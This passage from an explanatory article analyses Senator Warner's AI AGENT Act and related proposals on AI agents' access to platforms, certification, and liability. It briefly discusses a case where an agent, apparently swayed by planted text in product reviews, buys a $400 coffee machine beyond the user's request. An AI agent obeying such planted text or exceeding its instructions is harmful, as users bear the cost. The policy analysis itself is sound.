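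Warner introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists Warner as the only sponsor. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the introduced version has the same main components. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### Europe and Britain

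Goodman compares the bill to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, to make some of their services work with other companies' products. The Act also lets users authorize another company to receive the data they generate on a gatekeeper's service. An AI agent could use this right to see past orders, but not to place a new one. Zhang and Xu note that a platform can release data and still ban automated use of accounts.

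Goodman warns that enforcing the EU's rules against Apple and Meta has been difficult. Warner's draft bill could also be hard to enforce, because a platform can follow the wording of an access rule and still make the interface slow or awkward. The draft bill prohibits changes that unreasonably undermine access, but the FTC would have to distinguish them from ordinary redesigns.

Britain's competition regulator can impose interoperability requirements on a large technology company only after designating it as having a powerful and entrenched position. That power could support a rule on AI agents without creating a general right for account holders.

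### Who would certify AI agents

Zhang and Xu consider three possible certifiers. A platform knows its own systems best but may deliberately fail competitors' agents. A government agency has less reason to favor the platform but may be too slow to keep up with new agents and attacks. They see the most promise in independent auditors under public supervision, especially where the platform offers a competing agent.

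Warner's draft takes a similar approach. The FTC could recognize independent certifiers, and an agent with a certificate would be presumed to have met its duties. A certifier couldn't get most of its revenue from any single provider or platform. But the rule would still allow five AI companies that all want lenient tests to each supply a fifth of a certifier's revenue.

Zhang and Xu also want certification to depend on the task, so a certificate for comparing products would not cover payments. They want standards to change as new weaknesses appear. This matters because providers can change the model behind an agent overnight, and a test of the old model may reveal little about the new one. Frequent testing would be safer, but its cost could keep smaller providers out of the market.

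### How each rule decides cases 2 and 3

In both cases, the platform has forbidden the AI agent that the user wants. The table is for a platform large enough for Warner's bill to apply.

| Rule | Case 2: local agent | Case 3: cloud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Platform veto | Platform can refuse | Platform can refuse |
| Unconditional user right | Platform must admit the agent | Platform must admit the agent |
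| Pattison and colleagues | Platform must admit an agent that identifies itself, unless a concrete risk justifies refusal | Same, but stored passwords may justify stricter limits |
| Zhang and Xu | Platform must admit a certified agent | Platform must admit a certified agent |
| Warner's draft | Existing law applies in the user's browser; a registered agent can use the required interface | Existing law applies to a cloud browser on the ordinary website; a registered agent can use the required interface |

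None of these rules depends on which machine contacts the platform. Wu's presumption likewise applies to software carrying out a user's task, wherever it runs. The software's location can still be evidence of risk, especially if the provider stores passwords.

Any of the conditional rules would also give providers a reason to identify their agents, because that would help them get protected access. Currently, a local agent has an advantage if the platform can't recognize it.

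### Who would pay for failures

A right to access an account doesn't determine who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. Zhang and Xu suggest that responsibility should fall on whoever can best prevent or control the risk. Providers would be responsible for agents that exceed their instructions, platforms for careless security, users for instructions they know to be fraudulent, and certifiers for grossly negligent reviews. Providers of high-risk agents might also have to carry insurance or deposit money in advance.

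Under that approach, the provider would be the first party held responsible for the $400 coffee machine in case 4, because the agent went beyond the user's request. The platform might share the loss if it had ignored reports of planted text in its reviews. An insurer could pay the user promptly and argue with the companies later, though users would probably pay for some of the insurance through higher prices.

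Warner's bill doesn't allocate such losses, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Under the draft, the agent would probably have breached its duty to follow the user's directions, and the user could complain to the FTC. But the draft doesn't give the user a right to sue for the $400. It holds a provider responsible for "a pattern or practice of violations", which the purchase of a single coffee machine wouldn't establish. It would also set up a government working group on harm from agents' mistakes and misuse, but the group's task is to protect businesses and the government, with no mention of consumers.
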